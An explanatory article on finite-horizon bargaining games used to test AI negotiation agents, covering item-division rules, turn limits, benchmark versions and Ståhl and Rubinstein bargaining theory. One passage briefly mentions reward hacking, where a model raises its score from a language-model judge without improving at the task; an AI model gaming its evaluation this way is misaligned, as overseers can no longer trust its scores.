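# Finite-horizon bargaining games as tests of AI negotiation agents: turn limits, zero payoffs and their effect on behaviour

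## Bargaining over shared items before a turn limit

A finite-horizon bargaining game is a negotiation with a fixed limit on the number of moves. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a set of items, and if they don't agree before the moves run out, neither gets anything. Researchers use these games to test how well AI agents negotiate. The agents range from a few hand-written rules to large language models. Many researchers have used a version in which the players divide books, hats and balls.

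### One game, move by move

Suppose Ruth and Omar have to split one book, two hats and three balls. Both players can see these six items, called the *pool*. Each player has a *private valuation*, which is the number of points each item is worth to that player, and the other player cannot see it.

| Item | Number in the pool | Points each for Ruth | Points each for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 1 | 4 |
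| Hat | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ball | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Ruth and Omar each value the whole pool at ten points. The game stops after a fixed number of turns, called the *turn limit*, and each turn is one player's move. A limit of ten turns is common, but their game has four.

On turn 1, Ruth asks for both hats and all three balls, leaving Omar the book. She would score 9 and he would score 4, though she can't know his score because the book might be worth nothing to him or nearly everything. On turn 2, Omar rejects this by making a counteroffer. He asks for the book and both hats, leaving Ruth the balls, which would give him 10 points and her 3. On turn 3, Ruth asks for one hat and the three balls, leaving Omar the book and the other hat. Omar accepts on turn 4, so Ruth scores 6 and he scores 7.

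Omar could have made another counteroffer on turn 4, but Ruth would have had no turn left to accept it. The game would have ended without a deal, and both players would have scored zero under a rule called the *forced-zero ending*. This rule made Omar's last move the reply in an *ultimatum game*, in which one player makes a single offer, the other accepts or rejects it, and both score zero if it is rejected. Ruth's offer was generous, given her position. On turn 3 she could have gone back to her opening demand, and Omar, if he cared only about points, would have accepted 4 rather than get nothing. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison with the ultimatum game for a limit of ten turns.

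When players score zero unless they agree before a turn limit, power shifts towards whoever makes the last offer that the other player can still answer, and both players have a reason to hold out until few turns remain. It is hard to interpret an agent's score without knowing how strong these two effects are and whether AI agents respond to them as theory predicts.

Ruth and Omar reached an *efficient deal*, meaning that no other split would raise one player's score without lowering the other's. The items can be split in 24 ways (two for the book, three for the hats and four for the balls), and only four of these are efficient. Ruth gets all the balls in each of the four, and the scores, hers first, are 10 and 0, 9 and 4, 6 and 7, or 3 and 10. The players could easily have missed these deals. If they had agreed that Ruth would take the book, one hat and the balls, she would have scored 7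 and he would have scored 3. Swapping her book for his hat would then have raised the scores to 9 and 4, but neither player could have seen that without knowing the other's valuation.

### Conflict and common interest in the same pool

Each hat is worth three points to either Ruth or Omar, so whatever one gains by taking it, the other loses. But their combined score depends on who gets the book and the balls. The book adds four points if Omar gets it and one if Ruth does, while the balls add three if Ruth gets them and none if Omar does. The combined score can therefore range from 7 to 13.

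Chess, Go and two-player poker, among the games in which AI first became famous, are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's win is the other's loss. In *common-payoff* games, all players receive the same score and have no reason to compete. Bargaining belongs to the large class of *general-sum* games, which Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, define as having no restriction on how the players' scores relate. A bargaining agent will miss deals that are better for both players if it treats the other purely as an enemy, and will give too much away if it treats the other purely as a teammate.

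How much the players' interests conflict depends on their valuations. In a sample dialogue from *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), the pool is one book, one hat and three balls, and both players value the book at 1, the hat at 6 and each ball at 1, so every split totals ten points. The player who asked for the hat and two balls got them and scored 8, and the other scored 2. Negotiation researchers call a case like this *distributive*, or fixed-pie, and a case like Ruth and Omar's *integrative*, or win-win. Even with a fixed pie, the players share an interest in reaching a deal because both score zero without one, so the player who scored 2 still did better than by walking away.

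Players don't know at the outset which kind of case they are in. They could find out by telling each other their valuations, but a player who reveals a lot and hears little back is easy to exploit. *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, by Gratch, DeVault and colleagues, describes one way to do this, in which a player claims to want an item that is worthless to them, then concedes it in return for something of real value. Omar could have insisted on the balls for a turn or two, then conceded them to Ruth in exchange for her hat. A good negotiator has to manage both honest disclosure, which helps the pair find efficient deals, and concealment, which helps each player get a larger share of the deal.

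### Why researchers test agents this way

A player's score is the dot product *w · o*, where *w* lists the points each type of item is worth to the player and *o* lists how many of each the player received. This means multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the results, so Ruth scores (1 × 0) + (3 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 6. There are only 24 possible splits, so a program can also list them all and check whether the players' deal was efficient. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) say they chose the task partly because negotiation needs complicated language and reasoning, but "success is easy to measure".

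Exact scores also remove the need for a judge. When researchers train or test language models on social skills, they often have another language model grade the conversation. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) object that such judges are expensive, noisy and open to reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. They propose games whose rules determine the outcome. Their games involve teammates and hidden roles rather than the division of items, but the argument applies directly to bargaining, where the rules and the final split determine the score.

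This works best when the rules separate offers from talk. In Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, an online league for language-model players, a player can attach a short message to an offer, but only the offer, stated as exact numbers of items, is binding and counts towards the score. Nobody has to decide whether a message was a bluff, a plea or a lie, because any help it gave is reflected in the deal.

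The best demand also depends on the opponent. Demanding both hats may succeed against one opponent and fail badly against another, and an opponent may change strategy in response to the demand. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, argues on similar grounds that games are a robust test for language-model agents because they combine interaction with planning and reasoning under uncertainty. The Softmax league keeps two scripted players that do not adapt, one that concedes and one that refuses to, so playing them is closer to taking an exam with fixed answers.

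An agent would struggle to memorise good play. Li and colleagues estimate that in the ten-turn game the first player could face about 13 trillion situations that it can tell apart, and the second about 570 billion. The pool and the valuations also change from game to game, so an agent has to infer what its current opponent wants from the offers made so far.

Gratch and colleagues point out that changing a few numbers can produce very different negotiations. Changing the valuations turns a win-win case into a fixed-pie one. Changing the *outside option*, the amount a player receives if no deal is made, makes that player stronger or weaker. Adding a deadline creates time pressure. A researcher can therefore change only the turn limit and observe the effect on play, which is nearly impossible in negotiations over real contracts.

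The same simplicity is the main objection to the test. Gratch and colleagues complained in 2015 that automated negotiators usually exchanged only complete, formal offers and treated money as the sole source of value. People discuss one issue at a time, care about fairness and have relationships to maintain. An agent that scores well at dividing hats has shown it can handle hidden values, an opposing interest and a turn limit, but it may still be bad at much of what a human negotiator does. That limitation seems acceptable in a test meant to isolate the effect of a turn limit, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to infer from the scores how an agent would handle a salary negotiation.

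### From a storage locker to language models

DeVault, Mell and Gratch (2015) introduced the game in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent*, while trying to build an animated character that could negotiate aloud without awkward pauses or interruptions. They adapted multi-issue bargaining, a task they trace to work by Kelley and Schenitzki in 1972, into a story about two people dividing the contents of a storage locker: one painting, two lamps and three records. Each person had a private table of payoffs, and the value of the deal determined how many tickets each received in a lottery for $100.

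The pool was structured like Ruth and Omar's, but the players had fifteen minutes and no turn limit, and a pair that failed to agree still received a few lottery tickets, worth as much as one of their favourite items.

Two years later, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology introduced a version with books, hats and balls. They wanted to train neural networks to negotiate in English and needed many examples of people doing so. They collected 5,808 written negotiations from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They set the value of the whole pool at ten points for each player, which later versions have generally kept.

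At this stage, players could choose to stop without a deal after ten turns and score zero, but the game did not yet force them to stop. They also scored zero if they agreed to a deal in conversation and then reported different splits, which is a risk when the terms are left in ordinary prose.

Cao and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, removed that hazard by having agents send their proposals as numbers. Two players divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and a player could close the deal by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. The agents could also exchange strings of symbols with no preset meaning, because the research was about whether a language would emerge between them. Li and colleagues later combined the two approaches, using the books, hats and balls of the Facebook data with structured proposals and a limit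 of ten turns, five for each player.

Meanwhile, the game was becoming standard in research. OpenSpiel, DeepMind's free library of games and learning algorithms, lets researchers run their agents on the same code. When *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) introduced the library, it had more than twenty games, including chess, backgammon and small forms of poker, but none that resembled dividing a pool of items. Two such games have since been added. OpenSpiel's *Available games* credits "Bargaining" to the storage-locker and Facebook papers, and "Negotiation" to the Facebook paper and the one with the peppers.

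Language models now play the game too. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) compared models as negotiators by having them divide privately valued items. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) used the Facebook game for training. Its models converse freely but can close a deal only through a formal proposal and a formal acceptance, so writing "I agree" has no effect. The software also reminds the model of its own valuation before every turn, because untuned models tend to drift away from their assigned values in a long dialogue.

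In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), each language model negotiates over the books, hats and balls on behalf of a user. The user receives the points, has the private valuation and can give the model instructions that the other side does not see. NegotiateBench instead asks the model to write a program that negotiates. Its puzzle comes from a 2018 JavaScript contest run by the company Hola and uses the same pool that Ruth and Omar shared: a book, two hats and three balls. In the Softmax league, which adapted its game from OpenSpiel's "Bargaining", entrants submit a written strategy rather than a program. Anthropic's model Claude follows the strategy for up to ten turns, and both sides get zero if the turns run out.

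## How a game is dealt, played and ended

### Drawing the pool and the values

Each game begins with the software randomly drawing a pool of items and a set of private values for each player. Game theorists treat this draw as a move by an extra player called *chance*. Li and colleagues use pools of five to seven items, and their draws follow three rules. To state them, let *c* list how many items of each type are in the pool, and let *a* and *b* list what one item of each type is worth to players A and B. The values are non-negative whole numbers.

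1. The whole pool is worth the same to both players, usually ten points: *a · c* = *b · c* = 10.
2. Every type of item is worth something to at least one player: *aᵢ + bᵢ* > 0 for every type *i*.
3. At least one type is worth something to both players: *aᵢ × bᵢ* > 0 for some type *i*.

Equal totals put the two scores on one scale, so a 7 always means seven tenths of the most a player could have got. If the totals differed, a poor negotiator who drew high values could outscore a good one who drew low values. The rule against items worthless to both players removes choices that affect neither score. If neither player valued hats, for example, they could waste turns deciding who took them.

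The overlap rule gives the players something to negotiate about by requiring at least one item type to have value to both, which makes a 10–10 result impossible. Without the rule, A might value only the book and B only the hats and balls, and each could score ten by taking everything it valued.

*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) states the same three rules for any number of item types and any fixed total. *NegotiateBench* allows between two and ten types and requires equal totals, but its problem statement omits the other two rules, so a program might meet an item that neither player wants, or a game in which both players can score the maximum.

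Researchers often reuse old deals instead of generating new ones. Li and colleagues draw from 6,796 deals that Lewis and colleagues published with their human dialogues. Li and Wellman (2024) use the same deals in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* to compare 17 kinds of agent. They found that a player's values in these deals always come from one of 142 lists. Most of their learning algorithms trained on roughly a million games, so each deal would have come up about 147 times on average. This is fine for comparing agents that all trained on the same deals, but it doesn't show how they would handle a new pool of deals.

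### One deal, worked through

The pool from the opening example has one book, two hats and three balls, or *c* = (1, 2, 3). A has Ruth's values from that example, *a* = (1, 3, 1). B values the book at 4, a hat at nothing and a ball at 2, so *b* = (4, 0, 2). The pool is worth 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 to A and 4 + 0 + 6 = 10 to B. Each type of item has value for at least one player, and the book and the balls have value for both, so the deal satisfies all three rules.

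Of the 24 possible splits, five are efficient:

| A takes | B takes | A scores | B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hats | Book, 3 balls | 6 | 10 |
| 2 hats, 1 ball | Book, 2 balls | 7 | 8 |
| 2 hats, 2 balls | Book, 1 ball | 8 | 6 |
| 2 hats, 3 balls | Book | 9 | 4 |
| Everything | Nothing | 10 | 0 |

A gets both hats every time, because they are worth six points to A and nothing to B. A ball or the book would each give A one more point, but B loses two points if A takes a ball and four if A takes the book. The book should therefore be the last thing A asks for. Taking the hats and the book gives A 7 points and B 6, while taking a ball instead of the book gives A 7 and B 8.

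Splitting the items evenly does badly here. If A takes the book, one hat and one ball, each player has three items, and they score 5 and 4. Both would do better under any of the first three splits in the table.

The deal also favors B, even though the totals are equal. B can score ten while A still gets six, but A can score ten only if B gets nothing.

### What each player knows before the first offer

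A can see the pool but not B's values. It does know that they add up to ten across the pool, so *b₁* + 2*b₂* + 3*b₃* = 10, where the three unknowns are B's values for a book, a hat and a ball. This equation has 14 whole-number solutions:

| Value of a ball | Possible values (book, hat, ball) | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0, 0), (8, 1, 0), (6, 2, 0), (4, 3, 0), (2, 4, 0), (0, 5, 0) | 6 |
| 1 | (7, 0, 1), (5, 1, 1), (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 1) | 4 |
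| 2 | (4, 0, 2), (2, 1, 2), (0, 2, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 1 |

A wants every type of item, so the other two rules exclude none of the 14 lists. As far as A can tell, the book might be worth ten points to B or none.

B starts with better information. Hats are worth nothing to B, so A must want them, which rules out the four lists with a zero for hats. A must also want something that B wants, which rules out (0, 5, 0), where A would want only hats. Nine lists remain, and in all of them the two hats together are worth between two and eight points to A. B therefore knows before anyone has spoken that it can offer A something A values without losing any points. Under NegotiateBench's looser rules, B would face the same 14 possibilities as A.

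With this pool, 14 × 14 = 196 pairs of lists have equal totals. The rules exclude 54 of these because some item is worthless to both players, and 8 more because the players want entirely different items, which leaves 134. Konicki and colleagues draw uniformly from the remaining pairs, so at the start of a game, every list the other player could have, given a player's own list, is equally likely. When the deals come from an existing collection, some lists may be more common than others, and an agent could learn which.

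### The turn loop

After the draw, the game is a short loop. *T* is the turn limit.

```
draw the pool c and the private values a and b
standing offer = none

for turn = 1 to T:
    mover = first player if turn is odd, second player if even

    if mover accepts and there is a standing offer:
        score the standing offer for both players
        end the game

    else if mover proposes a legal split of c:
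        standing offer = that split

    else:
        apply the rule for invalid moves

both players score zero
```

On turn 1 there is nothing to accept, so the first player has to propose a split. From turn 2 onwards, the player to move can either accept or make a counteroffer. The worked deal therefore has 24 legal moves on the first turn and 25 on each later one. Across 10,000 games of random play, Li and Wellman counted an average of 23.5 legal moves per turn, including moves no sensible player would make, such as offering to take nothing.

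A counteroffer cancels the offer it answers. Suppose A proposes the 7–8 split on turn 3 and B rejects it to try for 10. If B decides on turn 6 to take the split after all, it can't accept A's earlier offer. It has to propose the split itself and wait for A's reply, and by then A may demand more.

Some versions add a third move, walking away. Konicki and colleagues include it because their players have outside options. In a game with a forced-zero ending, a player who cares only about points never gains by walking away, because leaving scores zero and staying can't score less.

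The environments differ in how much information about the state of the game they give the player. Li and Wellman's neural networks receive the pool, their own values, which player they are and the current turn number. In Softmax's league, the language model receives the pool, its values, the standing offer, the history of the match and its private notes. A NegotiateBench program receives the turn limit once, at the start, and after that only the partner's latest offer, so it has to count the turns itself. An agent that has lost count cannot respond sensibly to a deadline, so its mistakes near the end would reflect miscounting more than poor bargaining.

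The loop saves nothing between games. Softmax also hides the players behind aliases, and NegotiateBench forbids programs to store data between sessions. A player therefore can't build a reputation for toughness or punish an opponent's greedy demand in a later game.

### Which offer is the last that counts

In the loop above, accepting an offer takes a turn. An offer made on turn *T* therefore cannot be accepted, because the game ends before the other player can reply. The *last effective offer*, the last one the other player can still accept, is made on turn *T* − 1.

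In a ten-turn game that A starts, A makes the last effective offer, on turn 9. B has the tenth turn but can usefully do nothing except accept, because the game ends before A can answer a counteroffer. Suppose that on turn 9 A asks for both hats and all three balls, leaving B the book, which is worth 4 points to B. If B accepts, it gets those 4 points. If it makes a counteroffer, both players score zero.

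If the same game had nine turns, the last effective offer would fall on turn 8 and belong to B. One turn more or less hands it to the other player, and so does a small change in the wording of the limit:

| How the rules state the limit | Last effective offer | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns, where accepting uses a turn | Turn 9 | First player |
| 9 turns, where accepting uses a turn | Turn 8 | Second player |
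| 5 rounds, with one turn each per round | Turn 9 | First player |
| 10 offers, with a reply allowed to the tenth | Turn 10 | Second player |

The wording of NegotiateBench's instructions can easily mislead. They give the total number of offers as twice the number of rounds, which suggests that all ten offers in a five-round game can be accepted. But under the next rule, both players get nothing if the last turn is a counteroffer, so only the first nine can be. Because the total is always even, the first player always makes the last offer that can be accepted. The same is true in the game that Konicki and colleagues use, where player 1 opens every round.

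The meaning of "round" seems to vary between papers. In NegotiateBench and in Konicki and colleagues' paper, it means one turn by each player. Li and Wellman also set their limit in rounds, but their arithmetic for a ten-round game fits ten single turns.

The "Bargaining" entry in OpenSpiel's documentation lists two players, a random pool and hidden valuations, but doesn't give a turn limit or specify whether a player can accept an offer made on the last turn. Under Softmax's rules for its adaptation, each of the ten turns is either an offer or an acceptance, so turn 9 is the last chance to make an offer that the other player can accept. Anyone using a different version can check its rule by playing one game in which both sides refuse every offer before the final one, then trying to accept that offer.

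NegotiateBench's instructions to the competing models include a short example program that can make the same mistake. It accepts any offer worth at least half the total and otherwise demands every item it values. It counts down the rounds but never uses the count. If it played as B and A offered it the book on turn 10, it would reject the offer, because four points is less than half of ten, and demand the book and all three balls. A would have no turn left to accept, so both players would score zero.

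A fix would need to combine the countdown with the program's position as first or second player, which it also receives at the start. When the countdown reaches zero, the first player is about to make the last effective offer, while the second player has to accept or get nothing.

Calculations can also leave out the final turn. Li and Wellman estimate the number of situations a player could face in a ten-turn game by multiplying the 142 possible lists of values by 23.5 for each move already made. The first player's last decision comes on turn 9, after eight moves, which gives about 13 trillion situations. The second player's last decision comes on turn 10, after nine moves, which would give about 310 trillion. But their sum for the second player stops at turn 8, after seven moves, and comes to about 563 billion. It appears to omit the second player's reply to the last effective offer, which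 is the only decision that can't be postponed.

### Six versions of the game

The table compares six versions of the game. One comes from Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company known for data-science competitions, have language models play ten games against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the platform's bargaining rules. OpenSpiel's game has adjustable settings, so its row lists the ones Li and Wellman used.

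| Version | Pool | Private values | Limit | Messages | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues (2017) | Books, hats, balls | Pool worth 10 to each | Players may stop after 10 turns | Free English | Zero |
| Cao and colleagues (2018) | Peppers, cherries, strawberries | Hidden from the other player | Up to 10 turns | Symbols with no preset meaning | Zero |
| OpenSpiel, as used by Li and Wellman | Three types of item | Pool worth 10 to each | Adjustable; 10 or 30 | None | Zero |
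| Kaggle Game Arena | Books, hats, basketballs | Whole numbers | A turn limit | Chat, visible to both | Zero |
| Softmax | Books, hats, balls | Pool worth 10 to each | 10 turns | Optional, sent with an offer | Zero |
| *NegotiateBench* | 2 to 10 types of item | Equal totals | Two turns per round | None | Zero |

All six settings have a payoff of zero when there is no deal, which makes them recognisably the same game. They differ most in what the players can say to each other. In Li and Wellman's 30-turn setting, unlike the others, the game can stop at random before the limit and late deals are worth less.

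The players also differ. Li and Wellman's are mostly neural networks trained on the game, Game Arena's are language models, Softmax's follow a written strategy, and NegotiateBench's are programs. A high score could therefore come from good training, good reasoning during the game, a well-written prompt or sound code. The investment firm Paradigm runs a contest much like Softmax's, in which people write a strategy prompt for an agent that plays ten games against a standard opponent, dividing books, hats and balls.

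### Talking and making offers

With *structured offers*, where each proposal is a list of numbers, players can't report conflicting deals afterwards, as they could in Lewis and colleagues' version, but the conversation is less flexible. A NegotiateBench proposal must assign every item, so A can't suggest settling the hats first and coming back to the balls. A player also can't use a turn just to ask a question. In Softmax's league, a question must accompany an offer, and the other player may accept the offer without answering the question. In free conversation, a message may contain no offer, so ten messages might include only three or four proposals, and two readers could disagree about which was the last.

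Offers carry information even when the players can't talk. Suppose B's first move is to ask for the book and all three balls, leaving A both hats. If A takes this as a sign that B has no use for hats, only four of the 14 lists it considered possible for B remain: (10, 0, 0), (7, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 3). A still doesn't know what the book is worth to B, but it has learned that it can have the hats without conceding anything for them.

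B could have tried to hide this through a chat message or an offer. In a message, B can claim at no risk that it values hats highly. To make the same claim through an offer, it has to ask for hats, and A might agree. If B asks for the book and both hats and A accepts the three balls, B scores 4 and A scores 3, which is worse for both than 7–8. Bluffing is therefore riskier in a version without messages, and an agent that bluffs often in Game Arena might bluff less in NegotiateBench without being any more honest.

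In Konicki and colleagues' game, a player making an offer can also disclose whether its outside option is high or low. The software fills in the true value, so the player can withhold it but can't lie about it.

### Invalid moves and clocks

Language models and hand-written programs both make illegal moves, such as asking for three hats when the pool has two, or returning text where the software expects a list of numbers. The designer has to choose a penalty for such moves, and the choice affects the scores.

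In NegotiateBench, a program that crashes, returns an invalid value or takes more than five seconds over a turn is treated as having walked away, and both players score zero. If B's code crashes just as it is about to accept the 7–8 split, A loses seven points through no fault of its own. Every program meets the same opponents, which spreads these losses among them, but an average score still partly reflects how often other people's code failed. Awarding A some points for the unfinished game would be no better, because it would give A a reason to prefer an opponent's crash to a deal.

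Plomecka and colleagues describe a filter that excludes games from sessions the organisers have marked as invalid, so that a fault in Game Arena's own software does not count as a failed negotiation.

A game can also have a time limit, which is not part of the abstract game's rules. When people played against Li and colleagues' agents, a game stopped after ten moves without a deal or after 120 seconds, whichever came first. That allows an average of 12 seconds per move, so a person who thinks carefully about the first few offers could run out of time with several turns left.

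A score of zero doesn't show whether a player rejected a poor final offer on principle, lost count of the turns, sent an illegal move or ran out of time. Only a refusal reveals much about how the agent bargains, so an environment is considerably more useful if it records the reason for each failure as well as the score.

### Playing the same deal from both seats

Equal totals don't make a deal fair, as the worked example shows when NegotiateBench's example program plays against a copy of itself. If A starts, it demands everything, because it values every type of item. That would leave B with nothing, so B demands the book and the three balls. A accepts on turn 3, because the two hats left for it are worth six points, more than half its total. If B starts, it demands the book and balls immediately, and A accepts on turn 2.

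Either way, A scores 6 and B scores 10. The two programs are identical, so the four-point gap comes entirely from the values they drew. Someone who watched only this game would conclude that B was the better negotiator.

The usual remedy is to play the deal again with the seats swapped. Each program then scores 6 once and 10 once, so they tie. NegotiateBench does this for every pair of models, using the same set of deals each time so that no model benefits from an easier draw. Game Arena can do something similar by reusing the *random seed*, the number from which the software generates the deal. If only one of the two games has been played, the other stays in the queue, even when the organisers already have enough evidence to rank the two models. Each pair of models normally plays at most 80 bargaining games, 40 in each order.

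Swapping seats changes both the values a player holds and whether it moves first. This allows a fair comparison between two agents, but it can't show whether a seat's advantage came from its values or from the move order. To separate them, a researcher would need four games per deal, with each agent holding each set of values once as first player and once as second. The extra games would be worth running in a study of turn limits, where the effect of moving first is itself in question. Plomecka and colleagues rate the first proposer's advantage in Game Arena's bargaining as small, which is some reassurance about using the ordinary two-game version.

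Paradigm's contest alternates who moves first over its ten games. This balances the turn order, but it doesn't balance luck in the values each side is dealt unless the contest also replays the same deals with the seats reversed.

With enough games, good and bad draws average out and swapping seats is unnecessary. Li and Wellman ran 20,000 simulated games for each pairing of trained agents. Language models are too expensive to run at that scale. The 147,015 games across Game Arena's ten-game suite cost about $1.4 million in model fees. Softmax's league does not swap seats or play that many games within one contest. It draws a new pairing, pool and set of values for every match, and an episode has six matches among three players, so each player's result depends on four matches on average. The result of a single episode may therefore reflect the draw more than the negotiators, and only ratings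 built up over many episodes can be expected to average out these differences.

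## Why the turn limit gives power to whoever makes the last offer

Here the worked deal has ten turns, and A moves first. A book, a hat and a ball are worth 1, 3 and 1 to A, and 4, 0 and 2 to B. We assume for now that each player can see the other's values. *Backward induction*, which works out best play by reasoning back from the final move to the first, then gives a lopsided result.

### Reasoning back from turn ten

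On turn 10, a counteroffer would leave B with zero, so B should accept anything worth more than zero. A can predict this on turn 9. A has to leave B something of value, and it loses the least by giving up either the book or one ball. Each is worth one point to A, so A keeps 9.

On turn 8 B makes the offer, but A can get 9 by waiting one turn, so A should refuse anything lower. The only splits that give A at least 9 leave B with the book, one ball or nothing, so B does best by asking for the book. The same reasoning applies on turns 6, 4 and 2. A can refuse everything B proposes until turn 9, so the ten-turn negotiation works like an ultimatum game in which A makes the only offer.

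With a limit of nine turns, B makes the last effective offer. B can give A one hat and keep everything else, in which case B scores 10 and A scores 3. If B gives up both hats, A scores 6. Removing one turn lowers A's score by at least three points and raises B's by at least six.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, prove the general result for a pie that players can cut in any proportion. The players alternate offers, lose nothing by waiting, and both get zero if they refuse all *T* offers. Whoever makes offer *T* can reject every earlier proposal and always demand the whole pie. The other player will accept the last offer, so this plan guarantees the whole pie however many offers there are. The proof doesn't settle when the players agree, because the player who makes the last offer does equally well by getting the whole pie on the first turn.

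Indivisible items make the result slightly less extreme. A responder offered zero loses nothing by refusing, but if the pie is divisible, the proposer can offer an arbitrarily small share. *Lecture 14* (Ozdaglar, 2005) shows that when money comes in whole cents, backward induction allows two outcomes. Either the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts, or the proposer offers one cent because the responder would refuse zero. In the item game, the smallest offer above zero is the item A values least among those the other player wants, which is why A gets 9 and not 10.

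A also has no selfish reason to give up the book rather than a ball, since it scores 9 either way. B gets 4 points if A gives up the book but only 2 if A gives up a ball, so the second split is inefficient. A last proposer that cares only about its own score may still choose it.

### Ståhl's model: a limit and costly delay

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) credits the economist Ingolf Ståhl as the first to investigate alternating offers. Ståhl's *Bargaining Theory* (1972) used backward induction on games with a fixed turn limit. In the standard version of the model, each refusal multiplies the value of a deal by a *discount factor*, δ, which is less than one. If δ is 0.98, a deal worth 100 points now is worth 98 after one refusal.

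Let *s*(*T*) be the share of the pie that goes to the player who makes the first of *T* offers.

- With one offer, the game is an ultimatum game, so *s*(1) = 1.
- With two offers, the responder can refuse and take the whole pie on the next turn, which is worth δ now. The first proposer has to match that and keeps 1 − δ.
- With three offers, a responder who refuses becomes the first proposer in a two-offer game. That position is worth δ(1 − δ) now, so the first proposer keeps 1 − δ + δ².

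Each extra offer repeats the step, which gives *s*(*T*) = 1 − δ*s*(*T* − 1). University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* follows the chain back for odd *T* and arrives at the series 1 − δ + δ² − … + δ^(*T*−1). Summing the series gives one formula for odd limits and one for even limits:

- *s*(*T*) = (1 + δ^*T*) / (1 + δ) when *T* is odd and the first player makes the last offer
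- *s*(*T*) = (1 − δ^*T*) / (1 + δ) when *T* is even and the second player makes the last offer

| Offers allowed | Who makes the last offer | First player's share, δ = 0.98 | First player's share, δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Second player | 4% | 18% |
| 5 | First player | 96% | 84% |
| 9 | First player | 93% | 73% |
| 10 | Second player | 9% | 34% |
| 50 | Second player | 32% | 52% |
| 51 | First player | 69% | 53% |
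| No limit | Neither | 51% | 53% |

Adding one offer to a game of *T* offers changes the first player's share by δ^*T*, because the series gains one more term. With δ = 0.98, a fifth offer raises the first player's share by 92 percentage points. If delay doesn't reduce the payoff, δ is 1 and each added offer switches the share between 0 and 100%, however long the game is.

In Ståhl's model the responder answers each offer within the same period, so a ten-turn item game, in which only nine offers count, corresponds to *T* = 9. Setting *T* to 10 in these formulas is an easy mistake, and it gives the advantage to the wrong player.

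Ozdaglar also gives the shares for players who differ in patience, which show that a close deadline can outweigh a large difference. Suppose the first player's discount factor is 0.98 and the second player's is 0.90, so each round of delay reduces the value of the first player's share by 2% and the second player's by 10%. With no limit, the first player gets 85% of the pie. With a limit of four offers, the first player gets 19%, because the second player makes the last offer.

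### Rubinstein's model: no last turn

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved the alternating-offer game with no turn limit. Backward induction has no last turn from which to start, but the remaining game is the same every time a player makes an offer. If the player making an offer always expects a share *x*, a responder who refuses will get *x* one turn later, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer must therefore offer the responder δ*x*, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, and *x* = 1 / (1 + δ). With δ = 0.98, the first proposer gets 50.5% and the responder 49.5%. Ståhl's two formulas also approach 1 / (1 + δ) as *T* grows, because δ^*T* shrinks towards zero.

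One of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples shows how much of the power comes from the turn limit. In it, only one player makes offers, there is no turn limit, and neither player loses anything by waiting. Any split of the pie can be an equilibrium, because the responder can keep refusing bad offers without ever reaching a point where refusing means getting nothing. If the players are impatient, the sole proposer takes everything. Being the only one who can make offers therefore guarantees no advantage unless a deadline or impatience gives the responder something to lose by refusing.

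The table suggests that the advantage of making the last offer shrinks in a long enough game, at least when delay reduces the pie's value, but this depends on the pie being finely divisible. van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, analyse a pie made of indivisible units. Suppose it has ten units and δ is 0.98. A player who expects nine units on the next turn would rather wait than take eight now, because waiting loses 2% of the nine units' value while settling loses a whole unit. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, so the last proposer can still expect nine units at the start. By the paper's argument, a second player who makes the last offer gets at least 88% of the pie, however many offers there are. With a divisible pie and 100 offers, the same player would get 56%.

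Their units are worth the same to both players, unlike books and hats, so the 88% doesn't apply exactly to item games. But a ten-point pool with items worth one to four points can't be divided any more finely, so lengthening an item game from ten turns to a hundred probably wouldn't much reduce the advantage of making the last offer, even with mild discounting.

Current agents use both models. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a rule-based agent for the GLEE Competition, in which agents negotiate over money, prices and product recommendations. When it divides a sum of money, the agent calculates its equilibrium share with Ståhl's recursion if it knows the turn limit and with Rubinstein's formula if it doesn't. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes another agent that does the same.

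### The last offer when values are hidden

In the actual item game, A can't see what B wants. On turn 9 it has to choose an offer that may be worth nothing to B. Suppose A has learned nothing from the earlier turns, so the 14 lists of values that B might have are still equally likely, and suppose B accepts any positive amount. These are A's main options:

| A gives up | A keeps | Lists for which B accepts | A's expected score |
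|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 9 | 12 of 14 | 7.7 |
| Book and one ball | 8 | 13 of 14 | 7.4 |
| Book and one hat | 6 | 14 of 14 | 6.0 |
| One ball | 9 | 8 of 14 | 5.1 |
| One hat | 7 | 10 of 14 | 5.0 |

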